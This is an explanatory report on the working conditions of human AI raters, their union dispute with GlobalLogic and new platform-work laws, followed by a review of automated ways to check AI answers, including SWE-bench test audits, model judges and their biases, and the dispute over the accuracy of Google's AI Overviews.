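Somebody has to look at abusive content to teach a chatbot to refuse requests for it, or to check that it does. Seventy percent of the US respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive material. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% expected to lose their jobs if they did not sign. Opting out can also cost workers money. A Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying and of cats being tortured said there might be no other tasks available.

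Rachael Sawyer, who trains Google's AI to filter out violent and hateful material, including child sexual abuse, received a waiver acknowledging that the work could harm her mental health. She did not sign it. According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic seems to have let the matter drop, but Sawyer's working conditions stayed the same. Such a waiver may help an employer defend itself later, but it does not reduce raters' exposure to harmful material.

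Employers could limit raters' exposure to sensitive material, but only 1% of respondents had a cap on the time they spent on it. 62% said their employer offered no mental health support, and another 22% had access to therapy by phone or video. When asked what they would like, 63% chose paid time to recover and 35% chose the right to opt out. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, proposed moving people to other work at the same pay after six months to a year. This would limit each person's exposure, but more people would have to see the material.

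Some people choose the work knowing what it involves. A Digitive rater who had supported victims of crime always volunteered for sensitive tasks because "someone has to train the bot".

### Why people stay

Most raters in the survey worked from home and could set their own hours, and many wanted to keep their jobs if the pay improved. A mother in Pennsylvania worked while her daughter napped, because she could not afford childcare. A GlobalLogic contractor moved to online work after catching Covid three times in a job on a campus, with worse lasting symptoms each time. A third of respondents reported a disability, but only three of the 42 people counted in the results on accommodations had any, such as adjusted equipment or duties.

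Raters who cannot commute or work fixed hours benefit from flexible work, and a reform that ended it would leave some of them without any job. But they have few other employers to turn to, so a vendor can keep them at a wage that other workers would refuse.

### The dispute at GlobalLogic

Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher, was one of GlobalLogic's first 25 super raters in May 2023. On 21 January 2025, when the company had about 1,800 raters on Google's products, he and other union members used its internal social channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic restricted the use of those channels. In a recording the union shared, a manager encouraged raters to post jokes and memes but said money, days off and benefits were "more of a one-on-one thing".

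Levario complained to GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, and lost his job on the next working Monday. In an interview in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025), he said the company told him he had broken the new policy. Another super rater, Michael Bailey, recorded a disciplinary meeting at which a manager told him his efforts to "rally the troops" were having a negative effect. GlobalLogic fired him after a team leader found the recording in a private chat for union members. It also fired a woman who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join a union.

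US law protects employees who discuss their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer can sometimes restrict talk during working hours, but if it allows talk about films and pets, it must also allow talk about pay. The recording is therefore strong evidence for the union's complaint about the policy. It doesn't show why GlobalLogic dismissed each person. The company has given no public account of its reasons and declined to comment to Fraizer.

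GlobalLogic also laid off hundreds of raters in the first months of 2025. By May it had about 1,400 raters. Sawyer said people learned they had lost their jobs when their logins failed on a Monday morning. The layoffs affected many more people than the organisers, so they can't simply be counted as retaliation, though they would have made anyone more cautious about speaking up. Some raters expected software to take over their work. One at Digitive told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about rating AI tasks that were themselves about rating AI tasks.

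Google replied that "these individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet", that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions, and that Google audits suppliers against its code of conduct. Catherine Bracy, TechEquity's founder, argues in the Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) that layers of outsourcing let technology companies try to outsource their liability too. Google is right about who signs the contracts, but it still has considerable influence over the conditions of GlobalLogic's raters, because they support Google's engineers on Google's products and Google can end its contract with the vendor.

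The union took its complaints to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces employees' right to act together. The NLRB's dockets list three charges, beginning with *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025).

| Date filed | Main allegations | Companies named | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2025 | Retaliation, coercive rules | GlobalLogic, Hitachi | Open in December 2025 |
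| 7 March 2025 | Retaliation, coercive actions such as surveillance | GlobalLogic, Hitachi, Digitive | Open in November 2025 |
| 30 May 2025 | Discriminatory dismissal | GlobalLogic, Hitachi | Open in April 2026 |

The dockets list no hearings, settlements or decisions, although the NLRB warns that they omit some actions. One reason for the delay was that the board had too few members to decide cases after President Trump removed one in January 2025. The board has since regained a quorum under Republican leadership, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* (December 2026). If the union wins, the board can order GlobalLogic to change its rules and reinstate workers with back pay, but it cannot impose punitive damages.

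The charges do not name Google, so winning them would not oblige Google to negotiate with the raters. The union had already tried to get Google to negotiate with other contractors, who worked on YouTube Music and Google Help. The board ruled that Alphabet had enough control over them to count as their employer, but Alphabet refused to bargain, and in April 2025 a court nullified a board decision of this kind. Raters would therefore probably have to bargain separately at each of Google's seven to ten AI contractors.

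Organising has brought some gains even without formal bargaining rights. In 2023, after rallies and a petition, pay for Google search raters at the vendor Appen rose from as little as $10 an hour to $14, with $15 promised by the end of the year. Fortune (2023) reported the union's estimate that as many as 5,000 people benefited. In 2024, Google Help contractors at Accenture negotiated a full contract, with guaranteed remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs, six weeks' severance pay and a ban on software that monitors keystrokes. These contractors were not raters, but the terms address problems that raters describe.

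Outside the United States, content moderators from nine countries formed a global union alliance in April 2025. The alliance and the union federation UNI Global Union have since published eight protocols for safe moderation. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, no major technology company has put such recommendations into practice.

### A global convention for platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026. It is the first global treaty with binding standards for work through digital platforms. The vote was 406 to 8, with 38 abstentions, and the United States voted against it, according to the law firm Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*.

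The ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) defines a digital labour platform as a person or company that uses digital technology and automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work at a client's request, either online or at a particular location. A service such as Outlier fits this definition well. A platform worker is anyone paid to do such work, "regardless of their classification of status in employment", so independent contractors count. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds of labour it addresses.

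It is less clear whether the Convention's definition of a platform covers a vendor like GlobalLogic, which employs many of its raters by the hour and has human managers. A regulator could treat GlobalLogic as a platform if software allocates the tasks. Digitive would then be an intermediary, which the Convention defines to include firms in a subcontracting chain between the platform and the worker. A developer such as Google fits most easily into a third role, the client that requests the service.

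A country that ratifies the Convention must protect platform workers' freedom to organise and bargain collectively, and act against discrimination, forced labour and child labour. It must also take measures to prevent accidents, occupational diseases and other work-related injuries to health, and state who is responsible for what. This could require a platform to assess and reduce the psychological risk to raters who watch violent videos. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists pay, social security, algorithmic management and correct classification among the Convention's other subjects.

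The Convention may help less with unpaid waiting, because it defines remuneration as the amount due for "the work performed" under national law, a collective agreement or a contract. That definition alone doesn't settle whether an hour spent watching an empty task queue is work.

Countries can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where "special problems of a substantial nature" arise. They must first consult employers' and workers' organisations, then report their reasons to the ILO. Where practicable, they must later extend protection to the excluded groups. A government that wanted to attract labelling companies could try to use this clause to exclude online work, but it would have to defend the exclusion publicly.

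The Convention binds only countries that ratify it, which must then bring their law and practice into line. Given its vote, the United States is unlikely to ratify soon, so Gill and Levario can expect little from the Convention. Ratification by Kenya or India could matter more, because many raters live there and a national labour inspector could enforce the rules against local vendors. Enforcing them against a foreign platform with no office in the country would be harder. The preamble acknowledges that the client, the platform and the worker may all be in different countries.

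### The EU's Platform Work Directive

Member states of the European Union had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Like the Convention, it covers online work. It applies to companies that organise paid work at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. A crowd platform that hands out rating tasks should fall within it, but a conventional vendor whose managers assign the work may not. Workers who work for a platform through a staffing firm are still covered.

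The directive's main limit is that it protects only people who work in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. It covers a rater in Spain who works for an American platform, but not a rater in Kenya who judges answers for a European developer.

Where the directive applies, the law must presume that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, and the platform has to prove otherwise. A person must make any decision to suspend an account, and the worker can ask for written reasons and a review. If software alone imposed the three-month suspension at Outlier, as the worker suspected, suspending a rater in the EU the same way would be unlawful. Raters there already have some rights under data protection law, which also governs automated management, as OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026)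 explains.

### Do poor conditions make ratings less accurate?

AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that workers' lack of control over their work leads to "higher-risk AI systems". Their evidence is what workers told them. Some of it is hard to dispute, since nobody can properly check a three-hour video in five minutes. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater at GlobalLogic and a union member, said managers told raters to ask Gemini when they did not know something, rather than spend an hour researching it themselves. If that is accurate, Google was at times paying raters to check Gemini with Gemini's own help.

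A fact checker in Florida estimated that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work, but offered no count. A GlobalLogic rater in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover many of the answers she had to judge. A score produced this way may measure how well a rater guesses what the reviewer wants. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic also forbade content moderators to ask one another too many questions, which would make unclear rules harder to apply consistently.

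The survey did not compare labels with correct answers, so it cannot show how large the effect is. The experiments that made this comparison were not designed to test working conditions. Jain and colleagues could not separate the effect of more time from the effect of practice. The students in Hartmann's study, who cost more and were more accurate, had been chosen for their results in linguistics classes. Neither study shows what would happen if a vendor paid the same raters more.

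Some working conditions probably matter more than others. Time limits and training affect each judgement directly, so they are likely to influence accuracy. Low pay and insecurity are more likely to act indirectly, by causing raters to leave. Jain and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 75% to 83%. If practice explained the whole rise, a team in which half the raters were new would be right about 79% of the time. In their letter, the GlobalLogic raters put the cost of replacing 50 people at $540,000 or more, based on 30% of a $36,000 salary for each. The 30% is a general estimate, not a measurement at GlobalLogic, and it leaves out any loss of accuracy.

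Health insurance and paid holidays may have no measurable effect on the labels raters produce. As in other jobs, the workers' case for these benefits does not depend on whether they affect the work.

Vendors already collect much of the data needed to answer the question. Telus grades its raters every week on quality-control tasks, and timers record how long raters spend on their work. A vendor could give randomly chosen raters ten minutes instead of five for the same answers and see how many more errors they catch. Comparing fast and slow raters without such an experiment would be misleading, because difficult answers take longer to rate and are easier to get wrong. Pay is harder to vary fairly within a team, though Google could have compared the Appen raters' work before and after their raise in 2023.

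## Automated verification and the human work it still needs

Software could take over some of the raters' work by checking answers in four main ways. Three apply a standard that people have chosen, and a program applies a bad standard as consistently as a good one. The fourth measures only the model's confidence.

| Method | Standard | Errors it misses | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | A test, calculation or formal statement | Anything the test does not cover | Writing and auditing the tests |
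| Comparison with sources | Whether a source supports the claim | False claims that the source also makes | Choosing sources and settling conflicts between them |
| Model judge | Written criteria, as the judge interprets them | Errors the judge shares with the chatbot, and anything the criteria omit | Writing the criteria and comparing the judge with people |
| The model's own uncertainty | None, since it measures only how sure the model is | Confident mistakes | Checking doubtful answers and a sample of confident ones |

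### Exact checks

An exact check follows fixed rules and should give the same verdict every time. For the ferry chatbot, a program could compare the fare in each reply with the company's price table. This costs almost nothing, but if fares have changed since August and nobody has updated the table, the program will reject replies that give the new fare.

Proof checkers such as Lean take a mathematical theorem and its proof, both written in a formal language, and test whether each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. If the checker accepts the proof, the formal theorem is true, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. But the checker doesn't test whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, so a carelessly written theorem about differences may be true but differ from the one its author intended. A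 mathematician still has to read the theorem and its definitions, though not the proof, which is usually much longer.

Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They are weaker than proofs because they cover only those inputs. They can also check for the wrong thing, as happened with SWE-bench, a set of programming problems that developers use to compare coding models. Each problem comes from a request or fault that the maintainers of an open-source Python project had already resolved. The model receives the description and the old code, but not the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the model's change must pass two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, and the other checks that the change has not broken anything else.

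OpenAI knew that some of these tests were faulty. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it published 500 that had passed as SWE-bench Verified. When models' scores later stopped rising quickly, it had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems from this set that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

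In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a model that solved the problem with a function of any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. One description asked for a single repair to a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that made three repairs. The remaining seven had other faults.

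The 82 problems are 16% of the whole set. The 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that were hard for o3. For the same reason, the audit was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass.

Faulty tests can reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that the software's developers had added such a parameter in a later version. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description for some problems.

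OpenAI recommended that developers use another set, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public problems are broken, and retracts the recommendation. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious problems. AI agents then ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious problem and judged 249 to be broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete repairs pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all problems and the agents in 4.1%.

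The best model passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the problems are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory. The agents made the audit faster, but people still did a great deal of work. Engineers did more than 7,300 individual reviews across the original selection and the two audits to find out whether the "exact" checks tested the right thing.

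### Comparing an answer with sources

To check an answer against sources, a program splits it into claims, collects the pages the answer cites or searches for others, and picks out the relevant passages. A model then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned by the passages.

The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, contains examples of errors that comparing an answer with its source would and would not catch. One overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joining the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the organisation's own list of members, which included him. Checking the overview against that list should catch the error. The same check would not catch a false claim that the source supports. The journalist Thomas Germain wrote a blog post naming himself the winner of an invented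 hot-dog-eating championship, and a day later Google listed him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating.

Sources can also disagree. Google said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but it opened in May 1986. One of the three cited pages, from Wikipedia, gave both years. A person has to write the rule that a program uses to handle such conflicts.

Programs of this kind can come close to human verdicts when the sources are fixed. In *Peerify* (2026), which tests how well programs verify claims in peer reviews, automatically produced labels matched the human consensus on 271 of 300 claims. Such tests also need checking. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found wrong and ambiguous labels in the datasets researchers use to test fact-checking programs. A program flagged the suspicious cases, but five of the researchers had to review them by hand. They sometimes disagreed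 about whether the program's reasoning was correct, even when neither reviewer saw any ambiguity.

### How often model judges agree with experts

Many answers can't be checked with an exact test or against a single source. A developer can then write criteria, such as "gives a date with any price", and put them in a prompt for a model judge, together with the question and the chatbot's answer. The judge returns a verdict on each criterion. Staff compare some of its verdicts with people's, rewrite unclear criteria and let it grade the remaining answers. A judge can apply any of the five standards, but it has to interpret the wording, just as a human rater does.

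Recent model judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two reviewers and several model judges checked software designs against 852 specific criteria. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts and GPT-6 Astra score 72 research ideas. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts and GPT-5.5 chose the better of two AI-written research reports.

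| Task | Judge with a person | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no criteria for software designs (*SLR-Eval*) | 89.9% agreement | 89.6% agreement |
| Choosing the better report (*The Alien Space of Science*) | 68% agreement | 58% agreement |
| Scoring research ideas (*InsightPro*) | 0.59 correlation | 0.57 correlation |

Matching human judgement is an achievement when people agree on nine criteria in ten, but it is a low bar when two experts choose the same report only 58% of the time, since chance would give 50%. That second comparison also had only 50 human choices, so the judge's 68% could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. In *InsightPro*, the judge fell short of the experts on one quality, whether an idea was sound, which is probably the one that matters most for catching errors.

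Agreement also depends on which people a developer asks. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The same judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed with one another more closely, with one worker's ratings correlating at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But they were rating something different from the experts. Their scores varied with the article, but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did.

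The judges in this study were small, older models, but a better judge would not remove a disagreement between two groups of people. A developer has to decide whose ratings to use before it can call a judge accurate. Narayanan does not show that the experts were right. The experts also worked under different conditions, because they could see one another's scores before a second round of rating.

An AI judge that grades human writing well may do worse on text written by models. *BenGER* (2026) tested AI judges on solutions to German legal problems. Measured against one expert's grades, GPT-5.4-mini was good enough to replace a human reviewer on solutions written by people, but not on those written by models. Developers mainly use AI judges on model-written text, so they should test the judges on such text too.

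Model judges that agree with one another are not necessarily right either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges scored analyses of European human rights cases. Their agreement score for comprehensiveness was 0.41, compared with 0.09 for three human annotators, but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average. The judges had a common way of scoring that the annotators did not share. However, the annotators agreed so little that their average was unstable, and even an excellent judge could not have matched it closely.

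### Agreement by chance and known biases

As with human raters, a judge's overall agreement is a poor guide to how many errors it catches. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A judge that approves every answer gets a kappa of 0, even if 98% of the answers are right, because chance alone would produce the same agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports kappa for 21 judges in a study of about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51.

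Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but that explains only part of it. They put chance agreement at about one in three, because a judge can choose either answer or a tie. At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The percentages exclude comparisons that people called ties, and the kappas apparently include them, which would account for the rest of the gap. Their advice to report kappa is still good, as long as both figures cover the same comparisons.

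A judge's ranking also depended on the task. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the correct label on 96% of JudgeBench items. Developers should therefore not choose a model to judge facts by how well it predicts people's preferences.

Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers measure it by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. The split was about 69 to 31 for Qwen 3 8B and 62 to 38 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although both gave almost identical verdicts when asked again. GPT-5.4's split was 58 to 42, and Claude Opus 4.6's was almost even. Norman and colleagues had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so judges may behave differently in normal use. A developer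 can avoid this bias by scoring each answer in its own prompt, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) does with an AI dental hygiene coach.

Studies disagree on whether automated judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between an answer's length and the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) included pairs in which filler alone made one answer longer, and most of its five judges favoured the longer answer, though Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter one. The judges did identify when a longer answer was more complete. Among judges that also handle images, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length had more influence than position.

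Judges also tend to score their own answers higher, as *MM-JudgeBias* confirmed. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* reports that later research linked this bias to how familiar the text is to the judge, so using a model from another company may not remove it completely. *Judging the Judges* found that judges varied in which model family they preferred and did not always favour their own. Developers should therefore measure this bias for each judge rather than assume a fixed correction.

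### Teaching a judge one person's rules

A developer can improve agreement by letting a model learn from a particular person's labels. *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two trained coders (people who label text for research) who had each labelled about 330 messages from users of AI companion chatbots. The coders used the same guidelines but agreed on how intimate a message was only 34.8% of the time.

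CALICO turns the guidelines into a prompt, which a model uses to label some messages that a coder has already labelled. It then compares the two sets of labels, looks for patterns in the differences and adds rules to the prompt, which the coder can read and edit. Finally, it tests the new prompt on messages it has not used before.

| What the coders labelled | Coder A, before → after | Coder B, before → after |
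|---|---|---|
| Level of disclosure | 68.1% → 70.0% | 61.7% → 76.6% |
| Disclosure as confession | 52.6% → 82.0% | 49.6% → 50.1% |
| Depth of disclosure | 61.0% → 58.7% | 58.2% → 61.2% |
| Intimacy | 52.2% → 75.5% | 54.9% → 66.0% |
| Average | 58.5% → 71.5% | 56.1% → 63.5% |

The gains averaged 13.0 and 7.4 percentage points but were very uneven, and on depth the model agreed slightly less with coder A than before. Yuan and colleagues then tested each coder's intimacy prompt against the other coder's labels. With the prompt tuned to coder A, the model matched A on 75.2% of messages and B on 41.0%. With the prompt tuned to B, it matched B on 71.4% and A on 51.4%. The differences are large, though the test used only 35 messages. The model had learned each coder's reading of the guidelines rather than a clearer version that both would accept. CALICO can therefore copy a rater's judgement at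 scale, including its mistakes, but someone still has to decide which rater to copy.

Before trying to raise agreement further, a developer should find out how much of the disagreement comes from the task. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose having two additional people label a small sample with the same instructions as the model. If h is the share of these people's labels that differ from the reference labels, and m is the share of the model's, the part of m that they attribute to the task is

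m × h / (h + m)

If people differ from the reference labels on 20% of items and the model differs on 30%, this formula attributes 12 of the model's 30 percentage points to the task and 18 to the model. Xu and colleagues calculate this split separately for near misses and for larger errors. The formula is a rough convention, since if people and the model both differed on 20%, it would still attribute half of the model's errors to the model, although it did no worse than the people. The human sample is useful even without the formula, because if trained people can't reproduce the reference labels, better guidelines will probably help more than a better judge.

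### Human and model labels in the TikTok study

A developer can also use a model's labels to train a smaller, cheaper program that checks everything people post or a chatbot writes. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared training on a model's labels with training on human labels for recognising hostility towards immigrants in German comments on the TikTok accounts of six political parties. A model first picked out 25,974 comments about immigration from a collection of about 278,000.

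Six people from Prolific labelled 5,000 of these comments for $416. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 for $28, not counting $6 for the first selection. The workers and the model both answered whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile if both answers were yes.

The researchers used 3,800 of the human-labelled comments for training and the other 1,200 for development and testing. They trained four small language models as classifiers on each set of labels. The table gives their F1 scores, averaged over hostile and other comments. F1 accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect score is 1.

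| Source and number of training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3,800 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| GPT-5.2, 3,800 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.2, 24,774 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3.5, about 24,700 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

When the number of labels was equal, GPT-5.2's labels were about as good as human labels for training three of the four classifiers and better for the fourth. When the classifiers were trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels, three of the four beat those trained on human labels. Labels from Qwen3.5, a model anyone can download, roughly matched the human labels.

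Hakimi and colleagues estimate that the model cost about a tenth as much as human labelling, comparing $28 for the model's labels with $316 for human labels on the 3,800 training comments. The $316 figure spreads the $416 paid to human labellers evenly over all the comments, but only one person judged each training comment, while three or six people judged each test comment. If the payments are divided by judgement instead, the training labels cost about $165 and the test labels about $250. The model still cost about a sixth as much as the human training labels, and it labelled almost seven times as many comments. However, more than half of the human budget paid for the test labels, which were needed to check whether the classifiers worked, and the model's labels did not replace them.

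The overall scores don't show differences in the kinds of error. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2.13 false alarms for every hostile comment they missed. The figure was almost the same with GPT-5.2's labels (2.15), but it was 3.23 with Qwen3.5's. GPT-5.2 itself labelled comments about border control "hostile" 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 did so 55 points more often. Few of the comments were about this subject, so these gaps barely affected the averages. But a platform that relied on these labels could suppress ordinary criticism of border policy.

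People also confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had labelled hostile. The model's overall rate was 21.8%, whereas people would probably have labelled about 17% of an ordinary sample as hostile. The rate in the human test set was higher, at 21.7%, because the researchers had deliberately added comments that were likely to be hostile.

The wording of the task affected both people and models. In a trial with one broad question, people hardly agreed, and GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of comments hostile instead of 21.8%. It seemed to treat any mention of immigration in a negative comment as hostility. Splitting the question largely corrected this for subjects such as welfare and crime, but not for border control. Hakimi and colleagues say the model's advantage depends on this split. Their results are less clear, because with all the labels, the two versions produced classifiers that performed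 almost equally well.

The study covers one subject in one language, and its test labels came from six people living in Germany. An expert who relabelled 120 of the test comments agreed with the majority label on 88.3% of them, so the test labels were reasonable but not certain. Within those limits, the study is good evidence that models can supply most of the training labels for such a task. People still had to define hostility, notice that the first question was confusing and label the test set.

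### The model's own uncertainty

A developer can also estimate the model's confidence, which requires no reference answer. A program can record the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer, or submit the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Staff choose a threshold, and a person reviews the answers that score below it, or the chatbot withholds them.

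Having a model grade the same answer repeatedly works well for finding unclear cases. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had a model grade each answer ten times, with a setting that made its verdicts more random. They then read the answers on which the grades differed most. They found recurring problems, such as correct answers with extra information and numbers that were only approximately right, and rewrote parts of the grading instructions.

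But a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, the business professor Olivier Toubia explains to Ortiz (2026) that a model gives "Paris" a high probability as the capital of France because the word usually follows such a question, not because the model has verified it. According to nearly everything written about the ferry before September, bicycles travel free, so the chatbot may give the old fare with high confidence every time.

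The TikTok study suggests that training on model labels makes this problem worse. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their mistakes with more than 90% confidence. The share was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. A platform that sends only low-confidence cases to its moderators would therefore miss more of the errors. One sarcastic comment about assimilation could be read as mocking either tolerance or its opponents. Classifiers trained on each of the three sets of labels chose the reading that people had rejected, with 88% to 94% confidence. To find such mistakes, people also have to check a random sample of the confident answers.

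### Model judges in live systems

Companies already use model judges outside the laboratory. Norman and colleagues cite a survey of hundreds of such systems and DoorDash's description of how it uses language models to evaluate its search results. OpenAI used a grading model with web access to test GPT-5.2 on thousands of prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims in about 0.8% of cases and that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

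When errors are this rare, a judge's false alarms matter as much as a rater's. If a judge wrongly rejected only 0.5% of true claims, false alarms would make up more than half of the 0.8%. The developer therefore still needs human labels to correct the estimate.

False alarms also limit how well an automated judge can sort individual answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. It accepted only about 3% of the answers that people considered wrong, but rejected 15% of those they considered correct, often because they were true but not specific enough. If a judge with these error rates checked a million answers, of which 2% were wrong, it would flag about 19,400 wrong answers and 147,000 correct ones, so only about one in nine flagged answers would be wrong. It could still narrow down what people have to read, but a company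 could not let it block answers on its own.

The judge may also change. Norman and colleagues note that providers sometimes update models without telling customers, so a sudden rise in reported errors may come from a change in the judge rather than the chatbot. A developer can detect this by regularly running the judge on a fixed set of answers that people have labelled. People will need to update that set when facts change or users start asking about other things.

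### The dispute over the accuracy of AI Overviews

In April 2026, The New York Times reported that Google's AI Overviews were right about nine times out of ten. The newspaper had asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, to test them with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that OpenAI had published. Google objected to the judge, the reference answers and the choice of questions.

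According to Oumi's blog post, an automated browser entered each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and saved the passages it cited. GPT-5 compared the overview with SimpleQA's reference answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, decided whether the cited passages supported each claim. Oumi did this in late 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the hardest questions, and again in early 2026, when it used Gemini 3.

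| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews whose sources did not fully support them | 37% | 56% |

With Gemini 3, only 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. Oumi calls these "trustworthy", so by its own definition 61% were not, rather than the 50% in its headline. An unsupported claim may still be true. Google may also have used text that it didn't cite, as Oumi acknowledges. But the result shows that readers often can't confirm an overview by following its links.

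A Google spokesperson complained to Ortiz that the study "uses one AI to grade another". The objection named HallOumi, but according to Oumi, GPT-5 decided which answers were correct. That was fairly easy, because GPT-5 had a reference answer and did not need to know the subject, but this kind of grading can still go wrong. Haas and colleagues found answers that confused OpenAI's original SimpleQA grader, and *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of the test, found that the grader was too lenient towards answers that invented a reason for not knowing.

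Suppose the 91% is the judge's uncorrected verdict. If the judge rejects a share a of correct overviews and accepts a share b of wrong ones, then

true accuracy = (0.91 − b) / (1 − a − b)

If a and b are both 3%, true accuracy is about 94%. For true accuracy to be 99%, the judge would have to reject about 8% of correct overviews, which is a high error rate for short factual answers. The objection therefore makes the figure less precise but doesn't refute it.

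Oumi's check of its judges was weak. The only example it gives is a sample of 25 accurate overviews, on which HallOumi had no false positives and a false negative rate of about 3%. Even zero errors in 25 independent cases would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 11%. Oumi also published no margin of error, and it names GPT-5 as the judge of accuracy in one place and GPT-4 in another.

Google has better evidence about the reference answers, though it comes from its own researchers. Haas and colleagues reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. At one stage they removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, mostly because sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. They also corrected other answers and gave acceptable ranges for numerical ones. These changes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score without web search from 54.0 to 58.4.

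Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the old and new sets differ by only about 3%. That comparison is misleading. Cleaning the set raised the score, but Haas and colleagues then removed questions that leading models could all answer, which brought it back down to 55.6. The two effects nearly cancel out, so similar totals do not show that the old reference answers were sound.

Wrong reference answers could therefore explain a noticeable part of the 9% that Oumi counted as errors. If 3% of the references were wrong and the overviews answered those questions correctly, the real error rate would be 6%. The 145 removed questions don't show how common wrong references are in the full set, because the researchers had favoured questions that models got wrong, which are more likely to have wrong references. Wrong references can't easily explain the improvement from 85% to 91%, because Oumi used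 the same questions both times.

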